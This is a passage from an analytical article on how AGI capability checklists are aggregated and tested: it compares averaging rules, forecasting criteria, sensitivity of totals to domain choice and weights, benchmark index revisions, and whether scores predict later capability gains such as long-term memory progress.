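Fourati gives a more reasonable example, a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. This difference would raise the arithmetic mean by only three points, but it would raise the coherence score to about 54%. A gain that large is plausible if memory limits everything else, but more than a third of it would come from the first percentage point of memory storage.

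The same problem affects Fourati's evidence that the domain scores are inflated. GPT-4 has full marks for four of the five general knowledge items and zero for culture. Its arithmetic mean for the domain is 80%, but Fourati calculates a geometric mean of 6%, which is the fifth root of one in a million, the floor he uses in place of zero. Any system with one zero and four perfect scores would get the same result, and a floor of one in a hundred would raise it to 40%.

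GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% in his weighted geometric mean, mostly because it scored zero on adaptation, an item worth one of the domain's ten points. If item scores had a floor of 1%, it would fall to 48%. These calculations show that an average can hide a complete failure, but they can't show how much the average overstates a system's ability.

### A test without zeros

Fourati also applied his method to 17 benchmarks in subjects such as science, coding and visual puzzles, which Google DeepMind had used to compare four models from 2025. No model scored zero on any of them, so the floor has no effect and this is a fairer test of the method. He gives a coherence score only for Gemini 3 Pro, but the benchmark scores he lists are enough to calculate the other three.

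| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score | Lowest benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 67% | 61% | 67% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 40% | 11% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 42% | 17% | 40% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 36% | 7% | 33% | 0.5% |

The coherence score penalizes very low scores, as intended. Gemini 3 Pro has none, so it loses only 5 points, while each of the other models loses at least 16. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the runner-up almost doubles, from 14 points to 27.

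GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also change places. GPT-5.1 did better on 13 of the 17 benchmarks, although sometimes only slightly. But on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well a model understands computer screens, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Someone who wants a model to operate office software might agree with the new order, but someone who wants help with science questions probably wouldn't.

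All four models got their lowest scores on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard problems from mathematics contests. Most well-educated adults would presumably do badly on it too, so a score of 1% doesn't show that a model lacks part of general intelligence. But a score that low greatly reduces the harmonic mean. For GPT-5.1, MathArena Apex and ScreenSpot-Pro together account for 82% of the sum of reciprocals, leaving 18% for the other fifteen benchmarks.

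The low-exponent means therefore need scores on a comparable scale, where a low number always means that the system falls short of what people can do. Percentages of correct answers don't meet that requirement when the tests differ in difficulty, though human percentiles come closer.

### All-or-nothing rules

A scorer can also set a pass mark for every item and require the system to meet them all. This works like the minimum, since a system passes only if its weakest item does. It needs no weights or exponent, and it fits better than an average with the claim that every item is a necessary part of AGI.

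Scorers could use an all-or-nothing standard that requires a system to be above the human median in all ten faculties, which is one of the profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe. This standard is considerably harder to reach than the level of an ordinary adult, although the two sound alike.

Many people in the human sample who are above the median in one faculty are below it in another. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would be. A system could fail this standard and still have a stronger profile than most people in the sample.

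Measurement error makes the standard even harder to meet. Suppose a system is truly above the median in every faculty, but each test has a 10% chance of placing it below. If the errors are independent, the system has only a 35% chance of passing all ten tests. Reporting a margin of error for every faculty, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, would at least show when a system failed by less than that margin.

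Forecasters use all-or-nothing rules to decide what would count as the arrival of AGI. Two well-known questions on a public forecasting website ask when a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one will appear. An early version of the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can:

- reliably pass a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it;
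- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose questions require common sense to work out what a word such as "it" refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

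The system must also be integrated enough to, for example, explain its exam answers or describe its progress in the game. This rules out four specialized programs with a switch that selects between them. A typical college-educated person should find all four tasks easy.

The harder question's tasks need only be possible for some people. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, requires a single system that can:

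- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and participants can exchange text, images and audio;
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, when equipped with suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% on every subject in a large set of exam questions, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt.

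The condition about exam questions sets a 75% minimum for each subject and a required average across subjects. A system can offset 76% in law with 99% in biology, but with 60% in law it fails regardless of its other scores. This is a useful compromise for checklists generally. Like averaging with a low exponent, it limits how far high scores can offset low ones. But a zero fails outright, so the scorer doesn't have to choose a floor value to replace it, though they still have to justify the 75% minimum.

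In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), was October 17, 2027. The median for the harder question was June 2033. By June 2026, the medians had moved to June 23, 2028 for the easier question and February 2033 for the harder one.

Later in 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 3, 2027 for the easier question and November 8, 2030 for the harder one. Forecasters are still very uncertain. The middle half of the forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for the easier question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the harder one.

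These dates depend mostly on the condition that takes longest to meet. Suppose three of the four conditions each have a 95% chance of being met by the end of 2027, and the fourth has a 40% chance. The chance of meeting all four can't exceed 40%, and it is about 34% if the conditions are independent. Making the three easier conditions certain would add only about 6 points. A large improvement in mathematics or programming may therefore have little effect on the forecast, though it would raise a checklist average.

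*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) names the Turing test as the hardest of the easier question's four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Exam questions stay the same however the system answers, but judges in a Turing test can keep looking for whatever the system does worst, so they are in effect searching for its lowest score.

The model car task may be the last condition of the harder question to be met, and it is the kind of physical task that the AGI Score leaves out.

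The last condition to be met may also be delayed for reasons unrelated to ability. The easier question resolves only when someone demonstrates a system that meets the conditions, or its developers credibly state that it can. The question's author and two AI experts settle any dispute by vote. The question could stay open for months after a capable system exists because nobody has tested it on an old video game, or because the experts disagree about a Turing test.

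All-or-nothing rules measure partial progress poorly, because a system that meets three of the conditions gets the same result as one that meets none. If the AGI Score required full marks in every domain, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both fail. Counting the domains with full marks would distinguish them, since GPT-5 has two of the ten and GPT-4 has none. But that count would ignore the improvement in reasoning from 0% for GPT-4 to 70% for GPT-5.

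### Publishing a profile without a total

Each of these rules discards information that a reader might need. The simplest response is to publish the ten domain scores without combining them. Hendrycks and colleagues provide a total for convenience but warn that it "could be misleading", for example when a system scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage. They recommend reporting the domain scores as well as the total.

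GPT-5's total of 57% does not show how uneven its item scores are. It has full marks on 21 of the 47 items, zero on 18, and partial marks on only 8, so very few of its item scores are close to 57%.

Models can also be compared by their profiles, without a total. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains and the same in the other three. Its total is therefore at least as high as GPT-4's under any set of weights and any exponent, so it is the stronger model on this checklist regardless of how the argument about compensability is settled.

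When each of two systems scores higher on some items, a profile doesn't rank them, and people who need a ranking will probably calculate an average themselves. A published total at least has a stated formula that others can check. It also makes a series of models easier to follow over time than ten separate item scores would.

When each of two systems scores higher than the other on some items, their order depends on what they are for, so a general-purpose total can't determine it. Using the item scores, a hospital choosing a system to follow patients for months could reasonably reject any model without long-term memory, while a student who wants help with calculus could ignore memory.

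Fourati also doubts that one number is enough, and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside his coherence score and the full curve of power means. He goes further when discussing his 17 benchmarks, writing that a system with a bottleneck in an essential faculty "cannot be described as achieving a given fraction of AGI". This objection applies equally to his own 24% and to the 57%.

If scorers do publish a total, they should put the lowest domain score next to it, so readers can see which weakness the higher scores are offsetting. GPT-5's result would then be "57%, with 0% for long-term memory storage".

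## Testing how much the total depends on the items chosen

GPT-5's 57% comes from one list of ten domains, one set of weights and one formula. Other researchers could defend different choices for all three, which would give different totals. Sensitivity analysis means recomputing the total with such alternatives to see how much it changes. This can show which results depend on the list, but not which list is right.

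### The procedure

Statisticians developed the method for indexes that compare countries on, for example, competitiveness or innovation. Like the makers of an AI checklist, the makers of these indexes have to pick indicators, weight them and combine them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats uncertainty and sensitivity analysis as a separate step in building an index. In its worked example, the Technology Achievement Index, one of the checks is to remove two indicators and recompute the index.

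The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* gives a shorter version of this advice. It recommends that index makers identify the main uncertainties, including the choice of indicators, and measure their effect on scores or ranks. They should then find out which assumptions matter most and explain why particular countries move up or down. *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter in the manual for the index-building software COINr, recommends varying only assumptions that have plausible alternatives. The software can then rebuild the index many times with different settings.

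For a checklist of AI capabilities, this advice comes down to five steps:

1. Publish the scores, weights and formula, and calculate the original total for every system.
2. Remove one domain at a time, scale the remaining weights back up to 100% and recompute. Do the same for single items.
3. Add a domain that other researchers consider necessary. If nobody has tested the systems on it, recompute once with a score of zero and once with full marks.
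4. Draw the weights at random several thousand times and recompute each time.
5. Report the highest and lowest totals, the choices that produced them, and every case in which two systems changed places.

Reynolds proposes a narrower test, publishing how the total changes as λ goes from 0.6 to 0.9. In his weights, λ sets the balance between human test data and assumptions about causes. This test is easy to run, but it leaves the list of items unchanged.

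### One domain more or less

When all the domains count equally, the effect of dropping one is easy to calculate:

**Change in the total = (total − score of the dropped domain) ÷ (number of domains − 1)**

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so dropping that domain would raise its total by 57 ÷ 9 = 6.3 points. The table applies the formula to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for both models.

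| Domain dropped | GPT-4's total | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 57% |
| General knowledge | 21.1% | 53.3% |
| Reading and writing | 23.3% | 52.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.6% | 52.2% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 30.0% | 55.6% |
| Working memory | 27.8% | 58.9% |
| Long-term memory storage | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 25.6% | 58.9% |
| Visual processing | 30.0% | 58.9% |
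| Auditory processing | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Speed | 26.7% | 60.0% |

GPT-5's total ranges from 52% to 63%, and GPT-4's from 21% to 30%. Domains whose scores are furthest from the total affect it most. People can reasonably disagree about whether hearing belongs on the list, but leaving it out would change GPT-5's total by less than half a point. Leaving out memory storage would change it far more.

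Removing a single item changes the total less. If each domain keeps its 10% weight and its remaining items share that weight in proportion to their points, removing hallucination would raise GPT-5's total to 60%, and removing fluency would lower it to 53%. Removing any other item gives a total between these two. Hallucination and fluency are the only items in memory retrieval, so removing one leaves the other to determine the whole domain's score.

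Adding a domain similarly changes the total by the difference between the new domain's score and the old total, divided by the new number of domains. Physical skill is an obvious candidate, since the 2012 roadmap includes it and Google DeepMind's taxonomy includes control of a body. A model without a body would score zero, which would lower GPT-5's total to 52% and GPT-4's to 25%.

DeepMind's list also has metacognition and social cognition, for which the AGI Score has no domains. If a scorer added both, GPT-5's total could be anywhere from 48% to 64%, depending on how well it did in them. Adding physical skill as well would make the range 44% to 59%. If a scorer followed DeepMind in replacing speed with metacognition, the total would be between 54% and 64%. These ranges are wide because they allow for both complete failure and full marks. Testing metacognition would narrow them considerably.

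### Choosing half the list

Checklists can differ by more than one domain. Two of the papers that start from CHC theory keep only five domains. There are 252 ways to choose five of the AGI Score's ten domains, and GPT-5's total ranges from 30% to 84% depending on which five are chosen, with equal weights.

The lowest total comes from storage, retrieval, working memory, vision and speed. The highest comes from reading, mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and hearing. Both lists would look plausible to someone who hadn't seen the scores. A critic could defend the first as basic mental functions, and an enthusiast could defend the second as what educated people learn to do.

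Someone would have to pick the domains deliberately to reach either extreme, but GPT-5's total differs from 57% by more than 10 points in 88 of the 252 lists, or about a third.

GPT-4's totals range from 4% to 50% in the same exercise. Its total on its five best domains is 20 points higher than GPT-5's on its five worst, so totals from different lists should never be compared. When both models are scored on the same five domains, GPT-5 always leads, by between 6 and 54 points.

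### Random weights

The fourth step tests all the possible weights at once. A scorer can picture a stick one meter long, break it at nine random points, and use the lengths of the ten pieces as the weights. Every set of weights that adds up to 100% is then equally likely. The average total is the same as with equal weights, and there is an exact formula for how much the totals vary around it:

**Standard deviation of the total = standard deviation of the domain scores ÷ √(number of domains + 1)**

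The standard deviation on the right is calculated by dividing the sum of squared differences by n, because the domains are treated as the whole list rather than a sample. GPT-5's domain scores have a standard deviation of 31.3 points. Dividing by √11 gives a standard deviation of 9.4 points for its total, so about two-thirds of random weightings would put GPT-5 between 48% and 66%. The standard deviation for GPT-4's total is 8.1 points.

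The formula follows from the variances and covariances of the random weights. With n domains, each weight has a variance of (n − 1) ÷ [n²(n + 1)]. Raising one weight leaves less for the others, so every pair of weights has a covariance of −1 ÷ [n²(n + 1)]. The variance of the total is the sum of each weight's variance times its domain score squared, plus twice each pair's covariance times the product of the pair's scores. This simplifies to the variance of the domain scores divided by n + 1.

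In this formula, the total's sensitivity depends only on the number of domains and how uneven the scores are. A system with 57% in every domain would total 57% under any weights. GPT-5's total is so sensitive because its domain scores range from 0% to 100%.

Uniform random weights are a harsh test because the largest of the ten averages 29%, and few checklist makers would give one domain that much. Each weight has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If that were 3 points, which a scorer might find more realistic, the standard deviation of GPT-5's total would be only about 3 points. Anyone who reports a range of totals should therefore say how the weights were drawn.

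The random draws also leave out uncertainty about which domains to include and how to combine their scores. They can't give weight to a domain that isn't on the list, so adding domains is a separate step. They also assume a weighted average, and a formula that penalizes low scores, such as Fourati's, can lower GPT-5's total by more than 30 points.

### When the order of two systems is firm

GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in every domain, which decision theorists call dominance, so no set of non-negative weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The two models tie only if storage, retrieval and speed receive all the weight.

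Dominance covers only the domains on the list, so adding domains could in principle reverse the order. If GPT-4 got full marks and GPT-5 got zero in a new domain, GPT-5 would still lead by 18 points with equal weights. Three such domains would produce a tie, and a fourth would put GPT-4 ahead.

The order can also hold despite a grading error that breaks dominance. If GPT-4 should have scored 40% for speed instead of 30%, it would lead GPT-5 in that one domain. But if the other nine domains were weighted equally, speed would need more than 77% of the total weight for GPT-4 to have the higher total.

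Reasonable changes to the checklist move the 57% total by 5 or 10 points, but they don't change which of the two models scores higher.

Most comparisons between competing systems are less clear. If two systems are equally likely to lead in each of ten domains, and the results are independent, the chance that either one leads in all ten is 1 in 512. Usually each system leads in some domains, so the choice of domains can decide which has the higher total. The table shows two invented systems.

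| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 90% | 60% |
| Reasoning | 70% | 60% |
| Vision | 60% | 50% |
| Memory | 20% | 50% |
| **Average of all four** | **60%** | **55%** |
| Average without knowledge | 50% | 53% |
| Average with memory counted as two domains | 52% | 54% |

System A leads by 5 points on the full list, but changing the items can put B ahead without any change in either system. B leads if the checklist's makers leave out knowledge. B also leads if they split memory into storage and retrieval, as the AGI Score does, and both systems score the same on each half as on the whole.

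Weighting the domains at random shows how fragile A's lead is. When B leads in only one domain, the chance that B has the higher total is the product of one fraction for each of the other domains. Each fraction is B's lead divided by the sum of B's lead and A's lead in that other domain. Here that gives 30/60 × 30/40 × 30/40, or 28%. A would still have the higher total in 72% of weightings, so it is a reasonable guess that A is the stronger system, but the scores don't establish it.

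For longer lists, a scorer can apply the standard deviation formula to the differences between two systems' scores. GPT-5's average lead over GPT-4 is 30 points, almost four times its standard deviation of 7.9. System A's lead is 5 points, about half its standard deviation of 9.7, so it is only weak evidence about which system is better.

### An index that changed its tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results. Unlike the AGI Score, it isn't meant to measure distance from AGI. But the company revised the list of tests repeatedly during 2026, and the results show how such changes affect real models' scores.

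The January revision, version 4.0, added three tests and removed three. The top score dropped from 73 on the previous version to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

A revision in August changed much less. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade the answers to three of its tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, the largest increase was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was first with 63.

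In September, the company changed the tests themselves, in two revisions within days of each other. The table compares the weights before and after. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the earlier weights in June, and the later ones come from its announcement of version 4.3.

| Test | What it covers | Weight before September | Weight in version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 6% | Removed |
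| τ³-Banking | Customer service for a bank | 14% | Removed |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | 16% | Replaced |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Harder work of the same kind | – | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of files | – | 15% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | – | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks that span several business applications | – | 5% |
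| GDPval-AA v2 | Tasks from 44 occupations | 20% | 10% |
| Five other tests | Knowledge, science, coding and long documents | 44% | 50% |

The four new tests make up 40% of the revised index. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it made the first of the two revisions because models had come close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, it wanted tasks closer to real work, and tests with private questions or answers are harder for AI companies to train on. It had held back changes to keep the index stable while companies released major models, but decided that the field was moving too fast to wait longer.

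These are good reasons, but the totals fell sharply. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published two days before the first revision, scored Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 62 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 61.

| Model, at its strongest setting | Before the September revisions | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

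The new tests are harder, and the three models themselves did not get worse. Even the best model succeeded in only about a third of its attempts on GDP.pdf, where an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion.

The three models kept their order, but an older model, Claude Fable 5, seems to have passed Muse Spark 1.3. Before the revisions, Artificial Analysis placed Muse Spark 1.3 behind only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. On version 4.3, Claude Fable 5 was 2 points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3.

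The top of the ranking also changed between the two September revisions. Claude Fable 5.1 led on the first, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, and they tied at 53 on the next, version 4.3. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and a scientific coding test, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. If their unrounded totals were exactly equal, removing Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a tenth of the weight, would put Fable about 0.8 points ahead.

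Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is more secure, but most of it also comes from two components that make up 15% of the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol overall. It cut the hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, which adds about 2 points at a weight of 5%. Its 19-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds almost 2 more at a weight of 10%. Without those two components, its overall lead would be a little over 2 points.

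Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, so it doesn't beat its predecessor on every test. The September revisions halved that test's weight, and version 5.0, released in October, removed it. There is no sign that Artificial Analysis did this to help Astra, since it had been planning version 5 for months. But readers who care about the occupational tasks in GDPval would want to know that the total no longer includes them.

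Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks gives a rough idea of how often a new set of tests should change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose two index makers each choose ten tests, with none in common. Suppose also that every pair of tests correlates at 0.73, Epoch AI's median, and that the scores follow a bell curve. The two totals would then correlate at 0.96. They would rank about one pair of models in twelve in opposite orders, and most of those pairs would have close totals.

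The share of pairs that change places is probably higher among models released at about the same time, because Epoch AI's sample covers several years. If tests correlated at only 0.3 among current models, about one pair in five would change places. These are the pairs people most want to compare when choosing a model.

Between the start of September and November, Artificial Analysis removed five of the nine tests in its index and replaced the other four with newer or related versions. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on September 2 but later appeared at 37 on the company's page for the model, *Muse Spark 1.3*, presumably because of version 5 of the index.

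After these changes, Artificial Analysis sensibly rescores models on the new version, so everything in its current ranking is comparable. But scores announced before and after a revision can't be compared directly. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the first model in that series 52 in April, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave its successor 51 in July. Artificial Analysis had revised the index between the two announcements, and the original model scored only 43 on the July version. Meta had therefore gained 8 points, although the announced scores suggest it lost one.

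## Testing whether the score tracks later capability gains

A total that changes little under any reasonable choice of weights can still be a poor guide to what AI systems will do next. Predictive validity is how well a score set today predicts results that were not used to construct it. If the AGI Score has predictive validity, models with higher totals should do better on tasks outside the checklist, including tasks not yet written.

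### What a fair test needs

Scorers have to settle the score before anyone knows the outcome. This matters more for a checklist than for a benchmark, because Hendrycks and colleagues let scorers use the best tests available at the time. Someone who regraded GPT-5 in 2028 would know which abilities had turned out to matter and could let that influence their choice of tests, perhaps without meaning to.

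The outcome also has to be something the checklist doesn't already measure. A total score that includes mathematics will help predict the results of a mathematics contest, but partly because both measure mathematical ability. A better outcome would be how well a system runs a small online shop for a month.

Two scored models are far too few to test whether the score tracks later capability gains. With only GPT-4 and GPT-5, any quantity that was higher for GPT-5, including the year of release, correlates perfectly with the total. If the total and some later outcome correlated at 0.5 after controlling for release date, researchers would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the link at the 5% significance level.

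A checklist score has to predict later capability gains better than release date does, because newer models do better at almost everything. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a time horizon for ten models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A time horizon is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 14.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, which works out to a doubling every five months. Extending that trend predicts the time horizons of the next three models in the series from their release dates alone.

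| Model | Release | Horizon predicted from date | Horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 21.9 hours | 22.3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 25.2 hours | 30.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 33.2 hours | 37.7 hours |

The largest error is 18%, and the prediction used nothing about the three models except the month they came out. The comparison makes release date look like a better predictor than it is, because each of the ten models beat the one before it and ordinary models would fit the trend less well. A checklist could be more useful for comparing models that came out in the same month, since release date can't distinguish them.

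Another rival predictor is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found AI abilities highly correlated with it. A fair comparison would be to predict the outcome from date and compute, predict it again with the checklist total added, and compare the errors on models not used to fit the predictions. The total adds predictive value only if the second error is smaller.

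### What two insiders expected in October 2025

The AGI Score hasn't had such a test, but Khoja and Hiscott (2025) used its profile to make predictions in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. They went through the domains where GPT-5 lost points and judged how hard each gap would be to close. Adam Khoja co-authored the score, and Dan Hendrycks, another of its co-authors, contributed to drafting the article.

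They sorted advances into three sizes. The smallest is "business-as-usual" research and engineering. The next is a standard breakthrough, such as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. The largest is a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They thought business-as-usual engineering could probably close every gap except memory storage, which would need a standard breakthrough.

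| Gap | Where models stood in October 2025 | What they expected to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of the SPACE benchmark; people average 88.9% | Ordinary engineering |
| Physical intuition | The best models did slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2 | Ordinary engineering, with less confidence |
| Visual puzzles | Models were below human level on ARC-AGI | Ordinary engineering |
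| Visual working memory | GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, below the human average | Ordinary engineering |
| Hallucination | GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of SimpleQA questions | Ordinary engineering |
| Hearing and speed | No benchmark named | Ordinary engineering |
| Memory storage | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

The clearest result so far comes from visual puzzles. Khoja and Hiscott suspected that models' errors came from perception rather than reasoning. When an engineer enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, models did much worse. On Raven's matrices, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words.

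ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI, has since released a third edition, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the goal without instructions. People can solve all the environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with a plain harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's context-management features. With those features and at its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

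This fits the expectation of rapid progress. It doesn't show that ordinary engineering was enough, because ARC Prize describes Astra as a step change in capability, and Khoja and Hiscott gave no rule for distinguishing a series of good engineering improvements from a breakthrough. It also doesn't show whether perception had been the problem.

For spatial reasoning, their figures support a more precise prediction than the one they made. Scores on their part of SPACE rose by 27 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. At that pace, models would have matched the human average of 89% by about June 2026. If a leading model from late 2026 scored well below that on the same questions, it would count against them. MindCube scores rose by 21 points over the same period, from 38.8%. IntPhys 2 scores showed no trend to extend, and they said only that significant improvement would not surprise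 them.

Some indirect evidence on vision is encouraging. Thompson reports in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* that in July 2026 Anthropic and Andon Labs tested 15 models on flying a small drone through an office to find and follow a particular person. Claude Fable 5 beat the baseline set by people working with AI on four of the five subtasks. Flying the drone takes planning as well as spatial reasoning and navigation, so the result can't replace scores on SPACE or MindCube.

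Khoja and Hiscott considered hallucination tractable because Anthropic's models already hallucinated much less than OpenAI's. OpenAI has since improved. On Artificial Analysis' test, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, 41 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's 30% on SimpleQA, which is a different test. A fall that large supports the view that developers can reduce hallucination, though they haven't solved it.

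The expectation for hearing is almost impossible to check, because Khoja and Hiscott named neither a benchmark nor a date, and nobody can show that ordinary engineering won't eventually close a gap. They did give a good reason to expect improvement, arguing that large companies had neglected audio, since voice models from Sesame, a startup, still far outperformed theirs.

Khoja made one testable forecast. He gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model above 95% has lost fewer than 5 points, so it must have earned more than half of the 10 points for memory storage. The forecast therefore depends on the breakthrough. If the model failed the hallucination item, it must have lost less than one point everywhere else.

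His median is close to a straight-line extrapolation of the total score. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months from GPT-4's release to GPT-5's, and at that pace it would reach 95% in September 2028. If a model passes the threshold around then, the domain-by-domain analysis will have predicted no better than the straight line. The order of the gains would be a better test, because a straight line through the totals can't predict it. Khoja and Hiscott's analysis implies that vision, hearing and hallucination should improve steadily while storage stays near zero and then rises suddenly.

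Hendrycks and colleagues also predicted that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Almost anyone would have agreed, but nobody can confirm the prediction without a published total for a later model.

### Whether missing memory holds back the rest

Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck for current models, and they say that a mind's weakest parts severely limit its overall power, however good the other parts become. Later results can test these claims together, because if both are true, overall capability should have risen slowly for as long as the storage score stayed near zero.

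Researchers have worked on storage since GPT-5 came out, and *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* lists several attempts. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published Nested Learning, a design for models that keep memorizing new material while in use. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes coding software, said it was using people's reactions to its model to train a new version as often as every five hours. In April, ByteDance and Peking University published a method for adjusting some of a language model's weights as it receives new information.

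These are steps forward, but none clearly provides the kind of storage the AGI Score tests. Cursor pools many users' reactions, which can improve the model's behavior without storing what any one user said. Thompson calls the April method a stepping stone, not the breakthrough in continual learning he is waiting for. No published AGI Score shows whether a 2026 model would still get zero for storage.

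Meanwhile, other measures rose quickly. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems on long tasks, calculates time horizons mostly from software and research work. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. METR lowered its values for recent models by up to 20% between the two, too little to change the comparison. The Epoch AI figures are record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

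| Measure | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025): 153.1 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026): 162.5 | 9.4 points |
| METR time horizon | GPT-5 (August 2025): 3.6 hours | Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026): at least 16 hours | More than fourfold |
| WeirdML time horizon | GPT-5 (August 2025): 14.5 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 37.7 hours | 2.6-fold |

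Index points are hard to interpret on their own, but when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 9.4 points would be nearly two doublings. The index also rose by about 17 points a year over those seven months, compared with an average of 10 a year between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The earlier average includes a slow period before April 2024, so this isn't clear evidence of further acceleration, but it shows no sign of a slowdown.

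This is strong evidence against the claim that missing memory holds back every capability. But these measures hardly test memory between sessions, because a model can answer a benchmark question or finish a programming task in one session without remembering anything from earlier ones. Memory could still be the limit for an assistant that has to learn a company's habits over several months.

Defenders of the bottleneck claim can also reply that workarounds produced the gains. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a workaround can contribute. At the "low" effort setting, the model scored 17.5% without OpenAI's features for preserving its reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations, and 98.0% with them. These features change how the system carries information forward, though the environments don't require it to remember anything for a week.

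Such methods may fail on longer work. Khoja and Hiscott, like Hendrycks and colleagues, doubt that a large context window can replace memory on work that lasts for weeks. METR's tasks are too short to test this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that the longest takes a human about 30 hours, and describes the range as difficult to extend.

A direct test would give the same model projects that take a day, a week and a month, with its notes and context management turned on. If memory is the bottleneck, success should fall faster on the long projects than results on the shorter ones would suggest. Defenders of this view should say in advance at what project length they expect the faster decline. Otherwise, they can explain any further gain by saying that the workarounds haven't reached their limit yet.

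Economic data is less suitable for this test. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so the speed at which businesses adopt AI wouldn't count for or against it. But that disclaimer doesn't cover the bottleneck claim, which is about what AI systems can do.

### A countdown that slowed near 100%

For years, Alan Thompson has published a running percentage of progress toward AGI, so his record is longer than the AGI Score's. He defines AGI as a machine that performs as well as an average person and can act in the physical world. A reader objected that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being unable to move. Thompson replied that Hawking had full use of his body for his first two decades, and that the major intelligence tests for children involve handling objects.

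His countdown stood at 76% in July 2024, 94% in July 2025 and 98% in July 2026. It rose 18 points in the first year and 4 in the second, even though METR's horizons more than quadrupled in the second year.

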